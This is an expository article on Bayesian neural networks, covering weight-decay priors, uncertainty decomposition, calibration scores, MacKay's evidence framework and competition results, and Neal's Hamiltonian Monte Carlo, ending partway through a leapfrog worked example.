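# Bayesian neural networks, from MacKay's evidence framework to Bayesian deep learning

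## Probability distributions over a network's weights

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Ordinary training looks for a single good setting of the weights. The Bayesian approach assigns a probability to each setting that fits the data reasonably well, then averages the predictions of all these settings, weighted by their probabilities. The average is confident where the data lead the settings to agree, and less certain where the data leave the answer open and the settings differ. The physicist David MacKay and the statistician Radford Neal worked out the approach for neural networks in the early 1990s. Interest grew again in the 2010s, when deep networks had become accurate enough for medical imaging and driving but still assigned high confidence to some of their wrong answers. Researchers have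 disagreed ever since about whether the average can be computed, or approximated well, in a network with millions or billions of weights, and whether the resulting confidence estimates are reliable enough to use when errors have serious consequences.

### Weight decay as a prior

Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe a feedforward network as a stack of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it and passes that sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as the S-shaped tanh. With one input x, one layer of hidden units and one output y, the whole calculation is

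hⱼ = tanh(aⱼ + uⱼx)

y(x; w) = b + Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ

where w stands for all the weights a, u, v and b together. Training begins from random weights and lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the correct answers in the training data. Gradient descent, the standard method, computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves every weight a small step downhill.

The usual loss for predicting a quantity is the sum of squared errors. A flexible network can push this sum close to zero by fitting the noise in the data along with the pattern, but it then predicts badly on new cases (overfitting). A common remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This is called weight decay because, in plain gradient descent, the penalty shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step.

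This recipe has a probabilistic reading, which Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, sets out in a few lines. Suppose that each target tₙ equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/β. The probability of the training data D for a given setting of the weights, which statisticians call the likelihood, is then

p(D | w) ∝ exp(−(β/2) Σₙ (y(xₙ; w) − tₙ)²)

Suppose also that, before any data arrive, small weights seem more plausible than large ones, and that a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/α for each weight expresses this belief. That is the prior:

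p(w) ∝ exp(−(α/2) Σᵢ wᵢ²)

Multiplying the two, taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives

−log [p(D | w) p(w)] = (β/2) Σₙ (y(xₙ; w) − tₙ)² + (α/2) Σᵢ wᵢ² + constant

The first term is the squared error and the second is weight decay. Only the ratio α/β affects where the minimum lies, so anyone who picks a weight-decay coefficient implicitly assumes how large the weights are likely to be relative to the noise. The minimum is the most probable setting of the weights, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Conventional training with weight decay finds this estimate and ignores the rest of the posterior distribution.

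### The posterior and its average

Bayes' rule gives the full distribution over the weights once the data are in:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior. The denominator, known as the evidence, does not depend on w and only makes the probabilities sum to one, although MacKay would find a use for it in choosing between models. To predict the outcome y for a new input x, one averages the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

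p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This integral is the posterior predictive. If the posterior has one narrow peak, the integral is close to the conventional prediction, which uses only the MAP estimate of the weights. The two differ more when the posterior is broad.

If K weight settings w₁ to w_K are drawn at random from the posterior, the average (1/K) Σₖ p(y | x, wₖ) estimates the integral. Neal (2004), in *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a model small enough for brute force, a straight line that divides two classes of points in a plane. He drew 10,000 random lines from a prior and discarded every line that put any of seven training points on the wrong side. The 450 remaining lines are a sample from the posterior. For a new point, the predicted probability of a class is the fraction of these lines that place the point on that class's side. Each line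 assigns every point entirely to one class, but the average gives intermediate probabilities in the gap between the classes.

The technique eliminated more than 95% of the random draws from the prior, even though the problem had only seven data points and a few unknowns. With a real network and data set, it would eliminate practically all of them, and Neal warns that it will not carry over to realistic problems.

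The integral has no exact formula because most of a network's weights sit inside nonlinear functions. If the output were a linear function of the weights, the logarithm of the posterior would be quadratic, so the posterior would be Gaussian and the integral could be solved exactly. Numerical integration over a grid is impractical because the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of weights. Even Bishop's demonstration network, with one input and four tanh units, has 13 weights, so trying ten values for each would require 10¹³ evaluations.

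The posterior also has many separate peaks, or modes. Some are copies of one another, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. So does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A layer of H such units therefore has H! × 2ᴴ equivalent settings, or 384 for four units and about 3.7 billion for ten. These copies don't harm predictions because they all compute the same function. Other modes fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions elsewhere. A method that explores only one of them misses this disagreement, which averaging is meant to capture. Practical Bayesian methods therefore either use more sophisticated sampling or replace the posterior with a simpler distribution.

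### What averaging does to a prediction

In two-class classification, the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the network's raw output z, called the logit, into a probability. Suppose the posterior puts half its probability on each of two settings of the weights, which give logits of 4 and −1 for a certain input. The probabilities are then 0.98 and 0.27, and the posterior predictive probability is their average, 0.63.

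Averaging the logits first gives 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. The results differ because the logistic function flattens out at its ends. Moving one setting's logit from 3 to 4 raises its probability by barely three percentage points but raises the average of the two logits by half a unit, so the more extreme setting dominates. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that this choice alters both the confidence and the calibration of a combined prediction. Under Bayes' rule, the probabilities are averaged, which gives 0.63. This is less confident than 0.82 because the two settings disagree. If both had given a logit of 1.5, either procedure would have returned 0.82. A user who acts only above 0.8 would act on the averaged logit but not on the posterior predictive.

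### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

An ordinary coin has landed heads in half of thousands of tosses, and a trick coin has the same face on both sides, but nobody has checked which face. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both coins. The uncertainty about the ordinary coin is aleatoric (from *alea*, Latin for dice), meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome, and more tosses will not reduce it. The uncertainty about the trick coin is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge, and one toss removes it. Distinguishing the two cases requires the distribution over possible values for the probability of heads, which is concentrated near 0.5 for the ordinary coin and split between 0 and 1 for the trick coin.

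The usual way to make this split for a network uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part. The difference between them, called the mutual information between the answer and the weights, is the epistemic part. In the example with logits 4 and −1, the total is 0.95 bits. The individual predictions have entropies of 0.13 and 0.84 bits, which average 0.48, and the remaining 0.47 bits come from the disagreement between the predictions. When the output is a quantity, the variance splits in the same way. Bishop's approximate formula for the variance of a prediction adds the noise variance 1/β to a term for uncertainty in the weights, and this second term shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows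 without limit. In a demonstration with 30 noisy points from a sine curve, the error bars widened where points were scarce.

Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the model, however. As *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, even an ordinary toss becomes more predictable to someone with a full physical description of the coin. More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, though it is often defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove. If a training set contains tosses of every coin except the trick one, no amount of similar data will reveal which face the trick coin has, though a single look would. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves from a case of this sort that some uncertainty is not randomness, yet no amount of data from the usual source reduces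 it.

The algebra always produces an aleatoric and an epistemic score, but experiments have to establish whether these correspond to noise and ignorance in a particular network. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, discusses experiments in which aleatoric scores identified unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic scores did, and epistemic scores predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric scores did.

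### Measuring the quality of a probability

A set of predictions is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days for which a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain. The standard summary of calibration for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

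Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are binned. For example, a classifier makes 100 predictions, which are split into two bins. The first bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90, of which 48 are right, an accuracy of 0.80. The second holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. If the same 100 predictions go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.78, the accuracy is 0.74, and the ECE falls to 0.04, because overconfidence in the first group offsets underconfidence in the second.

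A predictor can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, observe that predicting the overall frequency of each class for every input gives perfect calibration but no information about any particular case. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning has a calibration error of zero. A second forecaster, who announces 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, also has an error of zero if it rains at exactly those rates, but these forecasts, unlike the first forecaster's, help people decide when to take an umbrella.

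Two other measures distinguish these forecasters. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to what actually happened. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, coded as 1 or 0. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Lower is better on both, and the constant forecaster has an NLL of 0.61 and a Brier score of 0.21, against 0.33 and 0.09 for the better one. The Brier score equals the variability of the outcomes, minus a term for how well the forecasts distinguish cases, plus a penalty for miscalibration. The variability is 0.21 and the penalty is zero for both forecasters, so the difference of 0.12 comes entirely from distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

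These scores also have weaknesses. NLL penalizes confident errors very heavily. It is 4.6 when the true answer received a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.11 when it received 0.9, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. The Brier score is rather insensitive to the probabilities of rare events, which may matter most.

All of this assumes that the test data resemble the training data. Under distribution shift, they do not. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, the inputs change but the correct answer is still among the known classes, as with blurred photographs. Accuracy usually falls, confidence should fall with it, and calibration can still be measured. In the second, an input belongs to none of the classes, as when a network trained to recognise animals and vehicles receives a picture of a house number. No answer is correct, so confidence cannot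 be compared with accuracy. Researchers instead test whether an uncertainty score ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, a task known as out-of-distribution detection. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Good results on ordinary test data do not guarantee good results in either situation. Ovadia and colleagues found that adjusting a network's confidence using held-out data gave good calibration on similar data, but not necessarily on shifted data.

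### Work before 1991

The probabilistic interpretation of training slightly predates MacKay's work. In *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990), Levin, Tishby and Solla required that minimising the error be equivalent to maximising a likelihood. They derived a distribution over all networks of a given architecture, in which a network's probability falls exponentially as its error increases. At about the same time, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun fitted a Gaussian around the trained weights, with its width set by the second derivatives of the loss (the Hessian). They used it to put an error bar on each output of a network that read handwritten digits. Their formulas included a factor β for the overall confidence in the training data, which they acknowledged was harder to measure than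 they would have liked.

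## MacKay's evidence framework, 1991 to 1994

Denker and LeCun's error bars depended on a factor β that they had no good way to measure. David MacKay's evidence framework estimates both β and the weight-decay constant α from the training data, and then compares different networks. In principle, none of this requires holding back data for testing. MacKay developed the framework in a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models* (1992), and in several papers from the same period.

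The theory predates MacKay's work. In *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), MacKay credits it to Stephen Gull and John Skilling, who had used it to reconstruct images from imperfect measurements. He traces Bayesian model comparison to a 1939 book by the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys. MacKay applied the method to neural networks, where the integrals have to be approximated.

### Three levels of inference

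The framework applies Bayes' rule three times. A model H here means a complete specification, comprising the network's architecture, the assumed form of the noise and the form of the prior. At level 1 the unknowns are the weights, at level 2 they are α and β, and at level 3 the unknown is the model itself:

1. p(w | D, α, β, H) = p(D | w, β, H) p(w | α, H) / p(D | α, β, H)
2. p(α, β | D, H) = p(D | α, β, H) p(α, β | H) / p(D | H)
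3. p(H | D) ∝ p(D | H) p(H)

The denominator at each level reappears as a factor at the next. The level 1 denominator, p(D | α, β, H), is not needed to find the MAP estimate, but at level 2 it measures how well a given α and β predicted the data. MacKay calls it the evidence for α and β. The level 2 denominator, p(D | H), is the evidence for the model. If there is no strong reason to favour one model beforehand, ranking the models by evidence is the same as ranking them by posterior probability.

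MacKay illustrates level 2 by fitting a curve with 60 adjustable coefficients to 37 noisy points. An α of 6,000 makes the curve too flat to follow the data, while a tiny α lets it oscillate wildly to fit the noise. The evidence peaks at α = 2.5, with a one-standard-deviation interval of 1.3 to 5.0. He also tried the usual alternative, choosing the α with the lowest error on fresh data. The best values from two test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set, differed by more than the width of that interval.

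### Best fit and the Occam factor

A more flexible model can fit the training data at least as well as a simpler one nested inside it, so one cannot choose between them by best fit alone. The evidence includes a penalty for flexibility because probabilities must sum to one. A model that could have produced many different data sets gives each only a small share of its probability. A simple model gives a larger share to the few data sets it can produce, so it has the higher evidence if one of those is observed.

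Suppose a model has one parameter, every value in a range of width 20 seems equally plausible at first, and the data narrow the range to a width of about 1. The evidence is then roughly the likelihood at the best value times 1/20. Gull called this penalty of 1/20 the Occam factor, after the principle that one should not prefer needlessly complex explanations. A model without the parameter has higher evidence unless the parameter improves the best likelihood more than twentyfold.

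For a network with k weights, the calculation starts from the function that training minimises,

M(w) = βE_D + αE_W

where E_D = ½ Σₙ (y(xₙ; w) − tₙ)² and E_W = ½ Σᵢ wᵢ². At the minimum, w_MP, the slope is zero, so a second-order expansion leaves only a constant and a quadratic term:

M(w) ≈ M(w_MP) + ½ (w − w_MP)ᵀ A (w − w_MP)

Here A is the Hessian of M at the minimum. The exponential of −M is then proportional to a Gaussian with covariance A⁻¹, and the integral of a Gaussian has an exact formula. It gives

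p(D | α, β, H) ≈ p(D | w_MP, β, H) × [p(w_MP | α, H) (2π)^(k/2) (det A)^(−1/2)]

This is the Laplace approximation to the evidence. The first factor is the best-fit likelihood, and the bracket is the Occam factor for k weights. The Occam factor is the ratio of the volume of weight space that remains plausible after training to the volume that was plausible before. The error bars on the weights already require A, so computing the evidence as well takes little extra computation.

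The symmetries of a network with H hidden units create H! × 2ᴴ equivalent peaks. The Gaussian covers only one of them, so MacKay multiplies the evidence by their number. Without this correction, the evidence for a network with twelve hidden units would be too low, relative to one with ten, by a factor of more than 500.

The Occam factor depends on more than the number of parameters. When MacKay fitted polynomials of increasing degree, the evidence rose steeply, peaked and then declined gently, because each added term let the polynomial produce new shapes. When he instead added evenly spaced bumps of a fixed width, the evidence levelled off and stayed level, because the width already limited how sharply the curve could bend and packing the bumps more closely produced hardly any new shapes.

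To check whether the evidence identifies the right model, MacKay generated a smooth data set from a Hermite function with three coefficients and compared several families of models on it. The Hermite family had a log evidence of 42.2, followed by a set of Gaussian bumps at 27.1. The best neural network, with six hidden units, reached 25.7. These are natural logarithms, so the gap of 15 means the true family was over a million times more probable than any rival. On a second data set with sharp corners, smooth curves called splines scored −5.6 and the best network −12.6, so a network was not the most probable model for either data set.

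This result is also backed by a guarantee that the true model has higher log evidence than any other fixed model, averaged over the data sets the true model would produce. This holds because the average difference between the two is a relative entropy, which is never negative. The guarantee applies only if the true model is among the candidates, and MacKay treats the case where all the candidates are poor as the way the framework can fail.

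### Counting the well-determined parameters

One could search for the best α and β by computing the evidence at many values, but setting its derivatives to zero gives a quicker method. Let λ₁, …, λ_k be the eigenvalues of the Hessian of βE_D. Each one measures how sharply the data fix the weights along one direction in weight space, and α measures how sharply the prior fixes them along every direction. The eigenvalues of A are therefore λₐ + α, and with N target values the log evidence is

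ln p(D | α, β, H) = −βE_D − αE_W − ½ Σₐ ln(λₐ + α) + (k/2) ln α + (N/2) ln β − (N/2) ln 2π

with E_D and E_W taken at w_MP. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

2αE_W = k − Σₐ α/(λₐ + α) = Σₐ λₐ/(λₐ + α) = γ

and the same step for β gives

2βE_D = N − γ

The quantity γ is the effective number of well-determined parameters. A direction with λ much larger than α adds nearly 1 to it, and a direction with λ much smaller than α adds nearly 0. With three weights, eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.1, and α = 1,

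γ = 100/101 + 10/11 + 0.1/1.1 = 0.990 + 0.909 + 0.091 ≈ 1.99

The data have in effect measured two of the three parameters. The posterior is 10%, 30% and 95% as wide as the prior along the three directions, so the third is almost as uncertain as it was before training.

Solving the two conditions for α and β gives rules for updating them:

α ← γ / Σᵢ wᵢ²

β ← (N − γ) / Σₙ (y(xₙ; w) − tₙ)²

The prior's variance, 1/α, becomes the sum of the squared weights divided by γ, the number of weights that the data have determined. The noise variance, 1/β, becomes the sum of the squared errors divided by N − γ, because each well-determined parameter absorbs about one data point's worth of noise. Dividing by N − 1 when estimating a standard deviation makes the same correction for one parameter, the mean. If the three-weight network above had 30 data points, squared errors summing to 7 and squared weights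 summing to 4, the next α would be 1.99/4 = 0.50, and the noise variance would be 7/(30 − 1.99) = 0.25.

A program trains the network for a while, computes A and γ, updates α and β, and resumes training until the values settle. The rules are exact only when M is quadratic in the weights. For a network they are approximate, because they leave out how the curvature changes as the minimum moves. Netlab, a later software toolbox, implements both rules and allows a separate α for each group of weights.

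### The robot arm

MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, tested the framework on a simulated two-joint robot arm. Each network predicted the two coordinates of the hand from the two joint angles. The training set held 200 input-output pairs, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 on the outputs. He trained about 100 networks with different numbers of hidden units and different random starting weights, then compared the evidence for each with its error on unseen data.

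The evidence peaked at 10 to 12 hidden units. Many solutions with poor evidence still predicted the unseen data well, so the evidence was not a reliable guide to performance. MacKay traced the problem to the prior, which used the same decay constant for every weight.

A single constant implies that the weights into the hidden units and the weights out of them have the same typical size, but their sizes depend on the units of measurement. If someone records the joint angles in degrees instead of radians, the input weights must shrink by a factor of 57 to compute the same function, and their contribution to the penalty falls by a factor of about 3,300, while the output weights don't change. A prior that treats the two alike therefore favours different functions depending on an arbitrary choice of units.

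MacKay gave separate decay rates to the weights from the inputs, the biases of the hidden units, and the weights and biases of the outputs. The new prior was more probable given the data, and it restored most of the expected correlation between evidence and test error. In a short conference paper, *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay calls the correlation "extremely good" with a well-matched prior and "much poorer" with a single decay rate.

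MacKay had a precedent for treating the failure as useful. By his account, the development of one method for sharpening blurred images stalled for years because nobody set α by Bayesian means. When Gull did so, the results were bad, which exposed a poor prior and led researchers to better ones. In the robot arm problem, a bad result also exposed a poor prior and led to a better one, but there the comparison with held-out data revealed the fault. The evidence could rank the two priors once both had been proposed, but a low value for a network did not show on its own that the prior was the cause.

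Even with a good prior, evidence and test error measure different things, because the evidence depends on the whole range of plausible weight settings and ordinary test error depends only on the single best one. Two models could have the same best curve, and so the same test error, but the one that was initially more flexible would have lower evidence. MacKay called the observed correlation between evidence and test error surprisingly good and acknowledged that no established theory connected the evidence to performance on new data.

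Thodberg's work in industry provided some outside support for the framework. *Bayesian Backprop in Action* (1993) applied it to spectroscopy at the Danish Meat Research Institute and extended it to networks with some connections removed. The networks with the highest evidence generalised well, and Thodberg combined them into a committee, a method similar to the deep ensembles of the 2010s.

### Moderated outputs

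For a network that predicts a quantity, the Gaussian approximation gives an error bar directly. If g is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, uncertainty in the weights contributes a variance of s² = gᵀA⁻¹g to the prediction. A classifier's output is already a probability, and MacKay's third paper of 1992, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, worked out how weight uncertainty should change that probability.

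The same formula gives the variance s² of the logit. The posterior predictive is then the average of the logistic function over a Gaussian with mean a, the logit at the MAP estimate, and variance s². This integral has no exact formula, but a close approximation is

p(class 1 | x, D) ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−κa)), with κ = 1/√(1 + πs²/8)

MacKay called the result a moderated output. Since κ is never above 1, it moves the probability towards one half, and moves it further when the weights are less certain. For example, a logit of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.95. If the logit's variance is 4, κ is 0.62, the moderated logit is 1.87 and the probability falls to about 0.87. A variance of 1 would give 0.93, and a variance of 25 would give 0.71.

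Moderation never moves a probability across 0.5, so a user who picks the likelier of two classes will make the same choices as before, but it can improve the stated confidence. Under the negative log-likelihood, reporting 0.87 instead of 0.95 raises the loss slightly when the prediction is right and lowers it much more when the prediction is wrong. The average loss falls if such predictions are wrong more than about one time in twelve. MacKay reported in his thesis that classifiers performed better when their predictions took the error bars into account.

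### Automatic relevance determination and the energy competition

Three decay constants worked better than one, and MacKay and Neal extended the idea with automatic relevance determination (ARD), which gives each input its own constant for the weights that lead from it to the hidden units. Data sets often include inputs unrelated to the target, but in a finite sample these inputs correlate with it by chance, and a network will use them. Under ARD, maximising the evidence makes a useless input's constant large, which holds its weights near zero, so nobody has to decide in advance which inputs to leave out.

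MacKay's *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes how this prior performed in a contest that an American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers ran from December 1992 to April 1993. In part A, entrants received four months of hourly readings from a building, 2,926 readings in total, and had to predict from the weather and the time how much electricity, cooling water and heating water it would use over the next 54 days. In part B, they had to use the readings of four cheap fixed sunlight sensors to predict the reading of an expensive one that tracked the sun.

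MacKay's entry won by a significant margin. For part A he supplied many inputs, including weather averages over periods from 2.5 hours to six days, and let training adjust 28 constants at once in each network. He trained about twenty networks per target, each with 4 to 8 hidden units. Each network took about a day to train on a workstation of the time.

The winning procedure departed from the framework in important ways. Computing the evidence numerically "proved problematic", so MacKay ranked the networks by their error on validation data. He trained on only a quarter of the part A data and kept the rest mainly for this ranking, although the same paper lists not needing a validation set as an advantage of the Bayesian method. He also removed by hand the data points that his first models fitted very badly, because his noise model did not account for outliers. Each final prediction was an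 average over a committee of networks, with nine networks in the committee for cooling water. He chose the size of each committee by validation error too, and in every case some committee did significantly better on the validation data than any single network.

To see how much ARD had contributed, he trained the finished networks further with the ordinary three constants. Their validation error rose by 5% to 30%. The results on the competition's test data were more mixed. The scores below are coefficients of variation, the typical error as a percentage of the average value, so lower is better.

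| Target | MacKay's entry | Same networks, ARD removed | Runner-up overall | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 16.9 |
| Cooling water | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| Heating water | 15.2 | 14.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 |
| Sunlight sensor (part B) | 3.20 | not given | 2.75 | 6.19 |

ARD improved MacKay's predictions for electricity and, slightly, for cooling water, but worsened those for heating water. Even so, nearly all of his lead over the runner-up came from heating water, since the runner-up matched him on cooling water and beat him on the sunlight sensor. The relation between heating and temperature shifted between the training and test periods. MacKay's networks predicted the shift, while most other entries had a large bias.

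ARD still played a part in the win, since the networks in the third column began from weights and inputs that it had helped to select. MacKay suggested that ARD may have helped most by guiding the choice of inputs, particularly the long weather averages. In part B it correctly rejected the day of the week and all the past readings, which he had included without realising that they could not matter.

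The organisers did not ask for error bars, so the competition tested only the accuracy of the predictions. The residuals suggest that error bars based on the training period would have been too narrow. The typical error on electricity rose from 28.0 in the training data to 64.7 in the test period, and errors for both kinds of water roughly doubled. MacKay later learned that the building was a university engineering centre in Texas. Students had stayed away for the first weeks of the test period, and the computer science department had moved out. A posterior over the weights describes uncertainty about a fixed relationship, so it does not account for changes like these.

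### Optimise alpha, or integrate it out?

MacKay admits that choosing α by maximising the evidence bothered him when he first encountered it, because it looks like choosing the prior after seeing the data. He justifies it as an approximation to the strict procedure, which averages over all values of α, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If the data determine α fairly precisely, nearly all the weight falls on values close to the best one, so using that value alone gives almost the same predictions.

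Wray Buntine and Andreas Weigend had proposed a different order in *Bayesian Back-Propagation* (1991). They first integrated over α, which can be done exactly, to obtain a prior for the weights that no longer contains α. They then found the peak of the resulting posterior and fitted a Gaussian there. In *Hyperparameters*, his reply to this and similar proposals, MacKay grants that the approach is attractive because it involves no approximation until after the peak has been found, and because the integral over α, once done, can be reused for every later data set.

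The two methods turn out to differ by a single symbol. With a prior that is flat in log α, integrating first leads to a peak at which the effective decay constant is

α_eff = k / Σᵢ wᵢ²

whereas the evidence framework has γ in place of k. If the data determine every weight, γ is close to k and the methods agree. If they leave many weights undetermined, as is common in neural networks, k is much larger than γ, and integrating first imposes far too much decay.

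MacKay demonstrates this with four objects, each measured once with a noise level of 1, giving readings of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. Both methods shrink these slightly towards zero and estimate the first value at 2.8 ± 0.9. He then adds four unmeasured objects, which carry no information and so should not change the first four estimates. In the evidence framework, those estimates stay the same because an unmeasured object adds nothing to γ. In the other method, k rises from 4 to 8, the effective constant rises from 0.145 to 79, and the estimate for the first object falls to 0.04 ± 0.11, which is badly wrong and has an error bar far too small to reflect the error.

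The cause is the geometry of high-dimensional space. In a Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions and unit variance, 90% of the probability lies in a shell of thickness 2.8 and radius about 31.6. The density at the centre is some 10²¹⁷ times higher than in the shell, but the centre has so little volume that it holds almost no probability. Integrating over α mixes Gaussians of many widths, and the narrowest ones produce the highest peak of the mixture. A Gaussian fitted at that peak misses most of the posterior. MacKay concludes that one should integrate over as many variables as possible and maximise over the few that remain. A network has many weights and few decay constants, so one should integrate over the weights.

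The example is a decisive argument against fitting a Gaussian after integrating out α, but not against integrating over everything when that is feasible, which MacKay also regards as ideal. His own approximation requires the data to determine at least a few parameters, because the uncertainty in ln α is about √(2/γ). He suggests that three are often enough. The data must also not conflict grossly with the model. His proof covers models that are linear in their parameters, and he expected the conclusions to extend to networks but did not prove it. ARD goes further beyond the proof because it maximises over dozens of constants. MacKay warned that maximising over many constants at once can give unrepresentative values, and he relied on the relevances of different inputs being roughly independent.

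### Size, data and curvature

MacKay acknowledged that the method would stop working for large networks, because inverting A or computing its determinant takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. This was no obstacle for his competition networks, which had a few hundred weights. With a million weights, however, A would have a trillion entries and each update would take roughly 10¹⁸ operations. Skilling had developed random estimates of the quantity needed for γ that take time proportional to only the square of the number of weights, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

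MacKay found that the off-diagonal terms of A were necessary. Keeping only the diagonal is simpler, but it treats the weights as independent. Suppose there are two weights, and the diagonal entries of A are both 10 and the off-diagonal entries both 9, so that raising one weight largely cancels the effect of lowering the other. The true variance is 2 for the difference between the weights and 0.105 for their sum, but the diagonal alone gives 0.2 for both. An output that depends on the difference would therefore get an error bar about a third as wide as it should be.

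The Gaussian approximation also becomes unreliable as the number of weights approaches the number of data points, because the posterior then spreads over regions where M is no longer close to quadratic. Modern networks commonly have more weights than training examples, but later researchers still brought the Laplace approximation and the evidence back for deep networks, using descriptions of the curvature that need less computation. In remarks included in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay still recommended thinking of model comparison as log-likelihoods plus Occam factors. He complained that people who did not understand the issues often wrote Monte Carlo programs that were supposed to compare models but did not. Neal (1996), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, developed Monte Carlo methods as an alternative to the Gaussian approximation, on the grounds that a Gaussian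 around one peak may describe a network's posterior badly.

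## Neal's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for networks, from 1992

MacKay's Gaussian approximation covers only one of the posterior's many peaks. Rasmussen's 1995 paper, *A Practical Monte Carlo Implementation of Bayesian Learning*, calls the approximation questionable even around that peak, especially when the network is large compared with the amount of data. Radford Neal instead drew samples of the weights from the posterior and averaged their predictions. His 1992 paper, *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, showed that this was feasible for a neural network. Running the sampler for longer brings the average as close as one likes to the true posterior predictive, whereas more computation does not remove the error of a Gaussian approximation.

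The sampling method came from physics, where Simon Duane and three colleagues had published it in 1987 as hybrid Monte Carlo. It is now usually called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC).

### Sampling with a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a sequence of states in which each state is chosen at random, with probabilities that depend on the one before. In Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the states are settings of the network's weights, and the rule for choosing the next state is designed so that, in the long run, the chain visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. The early states reflect the arbitrary starting point, so one discards them and averages the network's predictions over the rest.

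The simplest such rule is the Metropolis algorithm of 1953. It proposes a small random change to the weights and computes r, the posterior probability of the new setting divided by that of the old. If r is 1 or more, the chain moves to the new setting. Otherwise it moves with probability r, and if it doesn't move, the old setting is counted again in the average. The algorithm uses only this ratio, so the evidence p(D), which nobody can compute exactly for a network, cancels out.

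To see why this gives the right proportions, suppose setting A is twice as probable as setting B. The chain always accepts a proposed move from B to A, and accepts one from A to B half the time. If it is at A twice as often as at B, it moves equally often in each direction, so the proportions stay the same.

The Metropolis algorithm is far too slow for networks. Suppose the posterior is 1 unit wide in one direction of weight space and 0.01 wide in another. Most proposals much longer than 0.01 land outside the narrow region and are rejected, so the steps have to be about 0.01 long. A hundred such steps in a straight line would cross the wide direction, but random steps partly cancel, and n of them typically cover a distance of only √n steps. The crossing therefore takes about 10,000 steps, each requiring a pass through the training data. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*,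 calls this kind of sampling "hopelessly slow" for anything beyond toy networks.

### One Hamiltonian step

HMC avoids the random walk by treating the weights q as the position of an object that slides without friction over a landscape. The height of the landscape is the potential energy U(q) = −log p(q | D), up to an additive constant, so probable weights lie in the valleys. The method gives each weight a momentum pᵢ, with total kinetic energy K(p) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ², and samples position and momentum together with probability proportional to exp(−H), where H = U + K is the total energy. Because exp(−H) is the product of a factor for q and a factor for p, ignoring the momenta leaves samples from the posterior.

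Each update has three stages:

1. Draw a new momentum for every weight from a standard Gaussian.
2. Follow the motion for a fixed number of small "leapfrog" steps. With step size ε, each one computes p½ = p − (ε/2)U′(q), then q* = q + εp½, then p* = p½ − (ε/2)U′(q*).
3. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). Otherwise, return to the starting weights and count them again.

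The slope U′ is the same gradient that ordinary training computes by backpropagation, and the leapfrog steps resemble gradient descent with momentum.

A single weight with a standard Gaussian posterior makes the arithmetic easy, because then U = q²/2 and U′ = q. Start at q = 1 with p = 0 and take ε = 0.5:

p½ = 0 − 0.25 × 1 = −0.25

q* = 1 + 0.5 × (−0.25) = 0.875

p* = −0.25 − 0.25 × 0.875 = −0.469

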